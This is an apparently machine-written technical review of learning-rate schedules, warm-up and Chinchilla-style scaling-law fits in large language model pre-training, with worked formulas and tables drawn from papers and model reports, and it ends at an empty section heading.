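# Learning-Rate Schedules and Scaling-Law Fits in Large-Model Pre-Training

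## Background on learning rates, schedules and scaling laws

The learning rate is the number that sets how far a neural network's weights move at each step of training. Developers of large language models usually raise it from near zero at the start of a run and lower it again before the end. The rule for these changes is the learning-rate schedule. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build before they pay for the full run.

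Two claims about learning rates and scaling laws need testing. The first is that the schedule changes how fast training converges but not the loss it converges to. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tried a variety of learning rates and schedules and found results at convergence "largely independent of learning rate schedule". The second is that a scaling law is valid only if the researchers tuned the learning rate at every scale they used to fit it. These claims are in slight tension, since the first implies that the learning rate has little effect on the final result and the second implies that it can invalidate the fit. In their survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the importance of schedules as still under debate. They contrast Kaplan and colleagues with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues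 (2022), who found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the choice of decay does affect the final model.

### Loss, steps and the optimiser

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which aims to lower this loss on a very large body of text.

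At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text, along with the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is noisy because it comes from one batch rather than all the text, and larger batches reduce the noise. Current models use very large batches. NVIDIA trained its open model Nemotron 3 Super on batches of 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 25 million tokens per step, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). At that batch size, the full run of 25 trillion tokens comes to roughly a million steps.

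The rule that turns a gradient into a move is the optimiser, and the usual choice is AdamW. For each weight w it computes

w ← w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λw )

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term λw is weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. The division by √v matters for everything that follows. If every gradient doubled, m and √v would both double and the move would stay the same. The size of a step therefore depends mostly on η, the learning rate, and only weakly on how steep the loss is.

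Developers of some recent models train most of the weights with Muon, an optimiser that computes the update for a whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rescales Muon's updates so that learning rates chosen for AdamW still work. The learning rates that developers publish for the two optimisers are therefore at least roughly comparable.

### The common schedules

Let t be the current step, W the number of warm-up steps, T the number of steps in the whole run, η_max the peak learning rate, and r the final learning rate as a fraction of the peak. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the standard schedules in a common notation much like this one. All of them open with a linear warm-up:

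η(t) = η_max · t / W, for t ≤ W

After that they differ. Cosine decay follows half a wave of the cosine function down to the final value:

η(t) = η_max · ( r + (1 − r) · ½ · (1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))) )

Linear decay goes down in a straight line:

η(t) = η_max · ( r + (1 − r) · (T − t)/(T − W) )

The warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD, adds a step S at which decay begins. Between W and S the learning rate stays at η_max. From S to T it falls:

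η(t) = η_max · ( r + (1 − r) · (T − t)/(T − S) )

The final decay does not have to be linear. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fraction (T − t)/(T − S) with 1 − √((t − S)/(T − S)), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In the paper's experiments, this "1-sqrt" shape gave a lower loss than linear decay.

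This comparison of the schedules ignores warm-up and assumes that the final learning rate is zero and that WSD decays over the last fifth of the run. Halfway through the run, cosine and linear decay are both at 50% of the peak learning rate, and WSD is at 100%. With a tenth of the run left, cosine is at about 2%, linear decay at 10%, WSD with linear decay at 50%, and WSD with 1-sqrt decay at about 29%.

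The cosine and linear schedules also require a developer to fix the length of the run before it starts, because T appears in their formulas from the end of warm-up. In WSD, T has no effect until decay begins. Hägele and colleagues compared cosine runs of several lengths and found that the best model at any given step count came from the run planned to end there, rather than from one stopped early or continued past its planned end.

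### What recent models use

Mo and colleagues trace learning-rate schedules from the original Transformer, whose learning rate fell as the inverse square root of the step number, to the cosine schedules of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, and then to WSD, which the developers of the small model MiniCPM proposed in 2024.

Most developers of open models in 2026 hold the learning rate constant for a long time. DeepSeek did so for both versions of DeepSeek-V4 and again in a later run (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). NVIDIA used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule for Nemotron 3 Super and for its larger successor (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The developers of the Korean model A.X K2 kept the learning rate at its peak through most of a first stage of 6.4 trillion tokens and began the decay when they switched to higher-quality data (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

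The Japanese project LLM-jp took advantage of late decay by creating three branches from the main run of an 8-billion-parameter model and decaying the learning rate separately in each. The branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that benchmark scores rose quickly once each decay began. The developers kept the third branch as the final model from that phase.

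Five of the six models in the K2-Horizon family, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, go further and end pre-training at the peak learning rate, with no decay (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Instead, the developers average the weights of the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model). For the 32-billion-parameter model, they averaged six checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps apart. The explicit decay is postponed until mid-training, a shorter stage on more selected text, where the learning rate returns to its peak and then falls linearly to 10% of that value over about 1.1 trillion tokens.

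Some recent models still use cosine schedules. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection used one for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, and let the learning rate fall to a thousandth of its peak. The smallest K2-Horizon model also uses cosine. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model's cosine schedule was planned for 5.93 trillion tokens but cut off at 5.5 trillion. By then the learning rate had completed almost 99% of its planned fall, so the cut made little difference to the schedule's shape.

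*GLM-4.5* (2025) rejects WSD after early experiments in which models trained with it did worse on general benchmarks such as MMLU, and interprets this as a sign of underfitting during the constant phase. That does not fit well with the results of Hägele and colleagues, who trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and got average benchmark scores of 46.26 with cosine and 46.23 with a constant rate and a 1-sqrt decay. The disagreement may come from differences in the models and optimisers.

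| Model | Pre-training tokens | Peak learning rate | Warm-up | After warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 23.8 trillion | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,547 steps | Cosine to 0.1% of peak |
| *K2-Horizon*, 32B | 21.9 trillion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 steps | Constant to the end |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 45 trillion | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 steps | Constant to 28 trillion tokens, cosine to 10% of peak by 40 trillion, then held |
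| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro version | 33 trillion | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 steps | Constant for most of the run, then cosine to 10% of peak |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 billion tokens | Constant, then square-root decay to 1% of peak over the last 5 trillion tokens |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 billion tokens | Constant, then square-root decay to 1% of peak over the last 5 trillion tokens |

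Warm-up is short in every run, taking 1% of training for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 0.75% for Beam and under 0.3% for the K2-Horizon model. The final learning rate varies much more, from a tenth to a thousandth of the peak. Yano and colleagues say the current custom is to end the decay at 0 to 10% of the peak, and all the decays in the table end within that range.

### The scaling law and the compute budget

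The scaling law at issue comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They modelled the loss at the end of a run as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after a limited number of tokens. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

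The formula also separates converged loss from fixed-budget loss, which the claim about convergence tends to blur. If D grows without limit, the last term vanishes, leaving E + A/N^α, the converged loss of a model of size N. The whole expression gives the fixed-budget loss, which is the loss at the end of a run whose length was set in advance. Developers only ever measure the fixed-budget loss, so a schedule could change every loss they record without changing the converged loss.

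Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that a run takes. Kaplan and colleagues give the usual estimate. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole run

C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with input length. This part is small when the model is wide compared with that length.

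With a fixed budget C, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the loss:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA·N^−α = βB·(6/C)^β·N^β

and solving for N gives

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β)

The exponent a is called the allocation exponent. The best model size grows as compute to the power a, and the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 1 − a, which equals α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times larger trained on ten times more text. If β is larger than α, the penalty for limited data shrinks faster than the penalty for limited model size, so less new text is needed and more of the budget should go into size. Published values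 of a differ widely. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it near 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated a without fitting the loss formula. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, each on the number of tokens that would use up the budget, and plotted final loss against model size. The resulting IsoFLOP curve is shaped like a valley, because models on the left are too small to do well and models on the right have seen too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine lowest points. This gave a = 0.49, compared with 0.46 from the loss formula.

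### One run, one point

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, in batches of 0.5 million tokens, takes 20 billion / 0.5 million = 40,000 steps and uses 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Neighbouring points on the IsoFLOP curve for that budget might be a model half the size, trained on 40 billion tokens for 80,000 steps, and one twice the size, trained on 10 billion tokens for 20,000 steps.

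If these runs use a cosine schedule, its length has to match the length of each run. Suppose a researcher also wants to know the loss of the one-billion-parameter model after 10 billion tokens. Reading it off the existing run at step 20,000 gives the wrong value, because a cosine that will end at 10% of its peak at step 40,000 is still at 55% at step 20,000, whereas a run planned for 20,000 steps would have decayed to 10%. The two losses differ even though N and D are the same. Getting the proper value with cosine takes a second run from scratch, for 60,000 steps in all. With WSD and a decay over the last fifth, the researcher can branch off at step 16,000 and decay for 4,000 steps, for 44,000 steps in all. This reuse is the main compute saving that Hägele and colleagues propose for scaling-law research.

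Every point in a scaling-law fit comes from a run like this, with a particular peak learning rate and schedule. L(N, D) includes neither, so the fitted values of E, A, B, α and β absorb their effects on the loss. These effects can also change the allocation exponent, which depends on α and β.

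## Whether the schedule changes the converged loss

Kaplan and colleagues' claim concerns the converged loss, E + A/N^α, not the loss at the end of a fixed-budget run. The converged loss is hard to measure because it is the limit of training indefinitely. The evidence comes from very long runs of small models, comparisons of schedules at increasing lengths, and a theoretical argument that is exact for a simple loss surface but much less certain for a neural network.

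### The 2020 schedule scan

The experiment behind the claim is described in one short appendix. Kaplan and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model many times, using cosine decay, linear decay and several faster and slower decays, and compared the test losses. They concluded that the choice of schedule is "mostly irrelevant" as long as the summed learning rate (the total over all steps) is large enough, the run includes a warm-up, and the learning rate ends near zero. The remaining differences looked like noise. Losses varied by about 0.05 from run to run, so detecting a smaller effect would have required averaging several runs.

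The scan did not test the third condition. Its runs left out the decay to zero because the team had found that this decay tends to give a fixed improvement near the end of training. The scan is therefore not evidence that the final decay is unimportant.

A variation of 0.05 is also fairly large. In the paper's fit, converged loss falls as N^−0.076, and a 3-million-parameter model converges to about 3.7. Lowering that loss by 0.05 would take roughly 20% more parameters.

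The model was probably very close to convergence as well. The paper's standard run is 250,000 steps of about 0.5 million tokens, or 131 billion tokens in all. If the scan used that length, the model saw almost 44,000 tokens for each of its parameters, whereas the results of Hoffmann and colleagues imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is the best use of compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their training curves with

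L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (S_c/S)^0.76

where S is the number of steps (adjusted for batch size), S_c is about 2,100 and N_c is another fitted constant. The second term is the part of the loss that more training would remove. After 250,000 steps it is only about 0.03, and a schedule so poor that it wasted half the steps would add roughly another 0.02. The scan could not have detected that. It supports the claim about converged loss to within 0.05 for one tiny model, and it is very weak evidence about shorter runs.

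### A quadratic loss with noisy gradients

A model with a single weight shows why the claim can hold. Suppose the best value of the weight w is zero and the loss is

L(w) = L* + ½λw²

Here L* is the lowest possible loss and λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends around the minimum. (It is not the weight-decay coefficient that the same letter stands for in AdamW.) The true gradient is λw. Each batch gives λw + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Noise of this kind, with a variance that does not depend on w, is called additive. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weight by η times the measured gradient:

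w_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)·w_t − η·ξ_t

The noise averages to zero, so each step multiplies the mean error by 1 − ηλ. The mean error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the error it started with, and the weight diverges.

The noise does not cancel in the squared error. Writing m for the average of w²,

m_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)²·m_t + η²σ²

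The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. The two balance when m = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ)). Multiplying by ½λ gives the excess loss at which a constant learning rate settles:

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

With λ = σ² = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the mean error a hundredfold in about 44 steps and leaves a noise floor of about 0.026. A learning rate of 0.01 takes about 458 steps for the same cut and leaves a floor of about 0.0025. The higher rate settles at a higher loss, so with constant learning rates the schedule does change the limit.

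Decaying the learning rate to zero removes the floor, but decaying it too fast leaves some of the starting error in place. In a direction with curvature λ, the mean error shrinks roughly as e^(−λ × summed learning rate), so it vanishes only if the summed learning rate grows without limit. A learning rate that starts at 0.1 and halves every 100 steps sums to only 20, however long the run. That nearly eliminates the error where the curvature is 1, but where the curvature is 0.01, 82% of the starting error remains. In this model, all schedules that go to zero while their sum grows without limit reach the same loss, and other schedules generally do not.

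Two of the three conditions from 2020 match this result. A large enough summed learning rate removes the starting error, and the final decay removes the noise floor. The third, warm-up, does not matter here because the curvature is constant.

The same recursion gives the fixed-budget loss. The table below shows the excess loss at the end of a run with λ = σ² = 1 and a peak learning rate of 0.1.

| Schedule | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
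|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Linear decay to 10% of peak | 0.0034 | 0.0025 |
| WSD, linear decay to zero over the last fifth | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |

The last two schedules both have a limit of zero, and the difference between them shrinks tenfold when the run is a hundred times longer. Linear decay to 10% reaches a lower loss than WSD in the shorter run, but a higher loss in the longer one because it keeps a small noise floor that more training cannot remove.

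A real model has many directions with very different curvatures. The steepest one limits how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable, and the flattest ones determine how long convergence takes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the hundredfold reduction that takes 44 steps in a direction with curvature 1 takes about 46,000 steps in one with curvature 0.001. This is one reason to doubt that a run of ordinary length gets close to convergence.

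### Whether language models have a noise floor

The derivation assumes additive noise and plain SGD. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) proved in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* that both assumptions matter. They set the noise variance to σ₀² + σ₁²‖∇f‖², where ‖∇f‖ is the size of the true gradient. The first term is additive noise, and the second is multiplicative noise, which shrinks with the gradient and disappears at the minimum.

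With purely multiplicative noise, SGD's steps shrink along with the gradient, so a constant learning rate brings the loss all the way to its minimum. On the one-dimensional quadratic, a decay phase only slows convergence. In the paper's main numerical case (λ = 1, σ₁ = 0.5), the best constant rate is 0.8, which cuts the squared error to a fifth of its value at every step.

An optimiser that normalises its steps can have a nonzero loss floor under the same noise. The simplest example is signSGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has length η. If the weight is within η/2 of the minimum, the next step leaves it more than η/2 away. The loss therefore cannot settle at zero, and its floor is proportional to η². AdamW also normalises its steps, by dividing by √v, and its floor also grew as η² in simulations on the quadratic. The learning rate must then decay for the loss to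 reach zero, even though SGD would not need it to.

Singh and colleagues also tried a real task, training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and there Adam did not follow the pattern. It did best with no decay, and its training loss was 3.5 times higher under strong decay. The cause seems to be that the gradients shrank 500-fold during training, faster than Adam's running average of squared gradients could adjust. Adam's steps shrank too, from 33% of the length of a full sign step to 2%, so they are only approximately normalised.

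Language modelling is probably closer to the additive case. The digits network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which leaves little gradient noise. A language model cannot, because text is partly unpredictable. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out that even a model with perfect probabilities has a non-zero loss, so each batch still pushes its weights in some random direction. They prove that at such a minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise for a batch of B examples equals the curvature divided by B, or σ² = λ/B in one dimension. The example above, with λ = σ² = 1, satisfies this relation for a batch of one. For larger batches, the noise floor falls in proportion to 1/B. According to Singh and colleagues, any additive noise gives every method a floor that depends on the learning rate.

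Experiments with language models show what looks very much like this floor. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, trained a 610-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, using several schedules and six peak learning rates. The table gives the validation losses for a constant rate and for linear decay to zero.

| Peak learning rate | Constant | Linear decay to zero | Difference |
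|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.035 | 2.605 | 0.430 |
| 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.850 | 2.571 | 0.279 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.768 | 2.573 | 0.195 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.722 | 2.590 | 0.132 |
| 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.711 | 2.633 | 0.078 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.739 | 2.714 | 0.025 |

The constant runs show the same trade-off as the quadratic. Above 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ the loss rises with the learning rate, presumably because the floor rises, and below it the model does not make enough progress in the time available. With decay, the best peak learning rate is about eight times higher. Halving the learning rate does not halve the difference between the columns, although it would very nearly halve the quadratic's floor. But the difference does not measure the floor alone, since a run with decay also gives up some progress by taking smaller steps. Even at its best learning rate, the constant schedule ends with a loss 0.14 higher than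 the best run with decay, so the final loss in these runs depends on the schedule.

### Whether the gaps close as runs get longer

If schedules that decay to zero converge to the same loss, the differences between their losses should shrink as training gets longer. *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared three such schedules at 3 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. It used two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with 0.58 billion and about 4 billion parameters in total. The three runs in each row of the table had the same peak learning rate and warm-up.

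| Model and tokens | Linear | Cosine | Constant, then linear | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58B, 3 billion | 3.177 | 3.205 | 3.084 | 0.121 |
| 0.58B, 10 billion | 2.689 | 2.695 | 2.667 | 0.028 |
| 0.58B, 100 billion | 2.369 | 2.374 | 2.358 | 0.016 |
| 4B, 3 billion | 2.995 | 3.037 | 2.956 | 0.081 |
| 4B, 10 billion | 2.501 | 2.519 | 2.480 | 0.039 |

Between 3 and 10 billion tokens, the gap fell by a factor of more than four for the small model and about two for the large one, which has 4 billion parameters. This fits the idea that the gap depends on distance from convergence, because 10 billion tokens is a much shorter training run relative to the large model's size.

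There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Each step used about 4 million tokens, so the 3-billion-token runs lasted only around 700 steps, and the sharp early narrowing of the gap is largely the fading of an effect specific to very short runs. After that, ten times more data reduced the small model's gap only from 0.028 to 0.016. The runs also shared a peak learning rate instead of each using its own best one. This doesn't obviously favour any schedule, but it means the comparison was not between tuned schedules. The schedule with a constant phase also had a larger summed learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decay's shape.

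Xie and colleagues also prove that the cosine and constant-then-linear schedules have the same limit in their formula for the loss. This result is weaker than it sounds, because every term that depends on the schedule goes to zero as the number of steps grows, so the shared limit comes from the form they chose to fit. Their explanation of the 2020 result is more persuasive. They suggest that a 3-million-parameter model trained on a large dataset was already near its limit, which agrees with the estimate of 0.03 above.

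Bergsma and colleagues compared linear decay to zero with linear decay to 10% of the peak learning rate, and found that the advantage of decay to zero grew with the number of training tokens per parameter. With a 111-million-parameter model and only 2 tokens per parameter, decay to zero was worse at every peak learning rate. At 200 tokens per parameter, its loss was 1.6% lower when each schedule used its best peak learning rate. A 610-million-parameter model trained with decay to zero on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than the same model trained with decay to 10% on 200 tokens per parameter.

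These results are roughly what the quadratic predicts, and they do not refute the claim about convergence, which covers only schedules that end near zero. A schedule that stops at 10% of the peak learning rate keeps a noise floor, which makes up more of the excess loss as the rest disappears. However, decay to 10% has been the usual choice for large models, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the claim does not cover many of the runs to which people would like to apply it.

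Even schedules that end at zero differ in final loss. At 80 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay gave a loss about 0.84% lower than the best WSD run. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports a final loss of 2.9535 for linear decay over the whole run and 2.9660 for the best run with decay over the last 20%. That gap of 0.0125 is a quarter of the run-to-run variation in the 2020 scan, so it would almost certainly not have been detectable there.

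Both comparisons conflict with the results of Xie and colleagues, in whose experiments the schedule with a constant phase did better every time. The shared peak learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. If the peak was too low for linear decay, the schedule with a constant phase would have had an advantage simply from its larger summed learning rate.

### Different minima and different models

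The derivation assumes a quadratic loss, which has only one minimum, but a neural network's loss surface has many. Two schedules could both remove the starting error and the noise and still end in different places, with different losses. This is the main theoretical objection to the claim, and the derivation does not address it.

Xie and colleagues describe how the schedule might change the converged loss. While the learning rate is high, noise keeps the weights from settling in any one basin (the region around a minimum). A gradual decay gives them time to drift towards a better basin, whereas an abrupt one traps them where they are. The formula represents this with the integral of η′(t)², which is large when the learning rate changes quickly. With terms of this kind added, the formula picked one of the two best settings in 89% of tests, up from 66%. This is good evidence that abrupt changes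 affect the loss, but only indirect evidence about basins, because the experiments did not check whether the runs ended in different ones. As a schedule is stretched over a longer and longer run, the integral goes to zero, so even on this account the effect could disappear in the limit.

Schedules could also lead to different models with the same loss. Liu and colleagues studied this using artificial text whose exact statistics they knew, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they nearly reached it. On one dataset, ordinary training with AdamW gave a loss of 3.204 and 49.2% accuracy on a downstream classification task. A model trained to keep the loss low while making its internal representations less useful had a loss of 3.206 and 42.3% accuracy. In other runs, accuracy rose another 1.6 to 4 percentage points after the loss had stopped improving.

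Accuracy tracked flatness, or how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that once SGD reaches a connected set of equally good minima, gradient noise slowly moves the weights along the set towards flatter ones. The number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, so at a learning rate ten times lower, travelling the same distance takes a hundred times as many steps. This suggests two schedules could reach the same loss but end at quite different points, although the experiments used simplified data and did not vary the schedule.

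More recent work does vary the learning rate, mostly in models that go through further training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that decay during pre-training leaves a model at a sharper point, where the loss rises faster as the weights change, and that such models forget more when fine-tuned on new data. In SmolLM, a small open model, forgetting increased suddenly at the point in pre-training where the decay began. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models with 60 million parameters. Decay over 20% of the run gave the lowest pre-training loss, but decay over 5%, the shortest tested, gave the best balance between learning new data and forgetting old data. Raising the peak learning rate above the best value for pre-training loss also improved that balance.

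Yano and colleagues compared decay to zero, decay to 10% and no decay, and found that the models without decay did better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. In *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), a run with a constant learning rate ended at a loss of 3.308 but scored slightly better on benchmarks than a cosine run that ended at 3.218. This second result is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a single pair of runs and the difference in scores is slight.

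Most of these later comparisons involve models with different losses, so they do not reproduce the equal-loss result. Their practical point may be stronger, though, because the model with the worse loss was sometimes more useful. They do not contradict the claim about converged loss, which concerns only the loss, but a developer who accepts that claim could still have good reasons to care about the schedule.

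### How far real runs stop from convergence

Even if the schedule does not change the converged loss, compute-efficient training stops before convergence. Minimising Kaplan and colleagues' own formula for L(N, S) at a fixed amount of compute makes the second term 0.076/0.76, or 10%, of the first, so training should stop when the loss is about 10% above its converged value. They estimate that researchers more typically train to within about 2%. Stopping at 10% instead reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

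For a model with a converged loss of 2.5, the remaining 10% is 0.25. Most of the gaps between schedules in the experiments above are many times smaller, so these gaps could exist without any difference in the converged loss. Under the same formula, getting from 10% to 1% above the converged loss takes about 20 times as many steps.

Many developers now train well past the compute-efficient point because a smaller model costs less to run. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter. In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) found a case where the difference between schedules grew with training length. His method has no planned decay and returns a running average of the weights, which cancels much of the noise that decay would otherwise remove. It had no clear advantage over linear decay with a tuned learning rate at 20 and 100 tokens per parameter.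 At 1,000 it was clearly better, and for a 120-million-parameter model it matched a linear-decay run that was 45% longer.

A large saving in training time can correspond to a small difference in loss. Defazio fits his training curves with a/√(t + b) + c, where c is the converged loss. If the excess loss above c falls as 1/√t, a run that is 45% longer has only 17% less of it, and this difference shrinks to zero as training continues. The fitted c is 2.072 for a model with 500 million parameters and 1.887 for one with 2 billion. He gives no matching estimate for linear decay, so the experiment does not settle whether the two methods converge to the same loss, but it does show that their losses still differ at 1,000 tokens per parameter.

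## Why the learning rate is raised gradually at the start

Kaplan and colleagues made warm-up one of the conditions for their claim that the choice of schedule is mostly irrelevant, and nearly all developers of recent models use it. The usual reason is that a run starting at its peak learning rate often becomes unstable and sometimes fails. Experiments from 2026 show that the length of the warm-up also affects the final loss of runs that train without trouble.

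### What goes wrong without warm-up

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models of 93 million and 170 million parameters with a warm-up of only 16 steps. The loss fell quickly at first, but around the end of the warm-up it spiked and then stalled on a plateau. This happened at all five peak learning rates they tried, from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008), and higher rates produced higher spikes. At the highest rate, shorter warm-ups made spikes more likely. With no warm-up, the spikes were larger with batches of 0.49 million tokens than with batches of 7.8 million.

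The standard explanation for these failures involves sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface in any direction. Formally, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It sets the stability limit on the learning rate for the whole model, which was η < 2/λ in the earlier quadratic example.

The same limit explains the plateaus. On a quadratic with η = 2/λ, each step moves the weight to the mirror-image point across the minimum, where the loss is the same. Just below the limit the loss falls very slowly, and just above it the loss grows.

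AdamW rescales each weight's step by 1/√v, so the relevant quantity is the curvature after the same rescaling, known as preconditioned sharpness. Momentum (the running average m) raises the limit. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive it as

maximum stable preconditioned sharpness = (2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

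where β₁ is the fraction of m that carries over from one step to the next and γ is the weight-decay coefficient. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19 and weight decay is negligible, so the limit is about 38/η, which is also the figure in *Taming Curvature* (2026). At a learning rate of 0.001, the preconditioned sharpness can reach about 38,000 before the quadratic approximation predicts divergence.

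### Competing explanations

Zhou and colleagues argue that the loss surface is much sharper early in training than soon afterwards. They found that sharpness was very low at initialisation, shot up after the first step and then fell steeply. On this view, a high learning rate is dangerous only while the surface is sharp, and warm-up keeps the rate low until that stage has passed.

An older explanation is that Adam's v is unreliable early in training. Adam's running averages, m and v, start at zero, and the optimiser scales them up to compensate. On the first step, the scaled m equals the gradient and the scaled √v equals its absolute value, so every weight moves up or down by the full learning rate, however noisy its gradient was. For some time afterwards, v still depends on only a few batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, presents warm-up as a way to give v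 time to become reliable, and puts the typical length of warm-up at 1 to 5% of pre-training.

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer a reason for the sharpness to fall. They propose that the loss L limits it:

sharpness ≤ H₀ + H₁ · (L − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. They prove this for several simple networks, including a simplified transformer with one attention layer. The bound suggests a learning rate of 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁(L − L*)), which rises automatically as the loss falls.

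They also prove that raising the learning rate gradually can save time. A constant rate has to be low enough for the sharp surface at the start, and it stays that low for the rest of the run. Under an extra assumption about the size of the gradient, the number of steps needed with a constant rate grows roughly as the initial excess loss multiplied by the logarithm of the required accuracy. With a rising rate, it grows roughly as the sum of these two quantities, because the sharp surface slows only the early part of the run.

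This is a possible cause of what Zhou and colleagues measured rather than a rival to their account. The disagreement is over whether the trouble comes from the loss surface or from Adam, and most of the evidence favours the loss surface. Zhou and colleagues repeated the 16-step warm-up with Muon, which keeps no running average of squared gradients for the matrices it trains, and saw the same spikes and plateaus. They conclude that AdamW's start-up problems are not the cause. That may be slightly too strong, because developers who use Muon usually still train the embeddings and output layer with AdamW.

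Alimisis and colleagues measured a proxy for sharpness in models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, trained using plain SGD with clipped gradients. For much of early training, the proxy fell roughly linearly with the loss. SGD has no second-moment estimates, so the early fall in sharpness does not depend on Adam.

A practical version of the schedule divides the planned learning rate by L/C whenever the batch loss L is above a threshold C. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so with C = 4 it would start at 37% of its peak learning rate and reach the peak when the loss falls to 4. In tests where the peak learning rate was tuned separately for each method, this schedule did about as well as linear warm-up of tuned length, and both did better than no warm-up. The learning rate therefore probably does not have to start near zero.

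The theory's extension to noisy gradients assumes that one set of weights can minimise the loss on every example at once, which is impossible for a language model. Warm-up may also be needed for more than one reason. Alimisis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kosson and colleagues, who found that limiting the size of each update only partly removed the need for warm-up.

### Sharpness during pre-training

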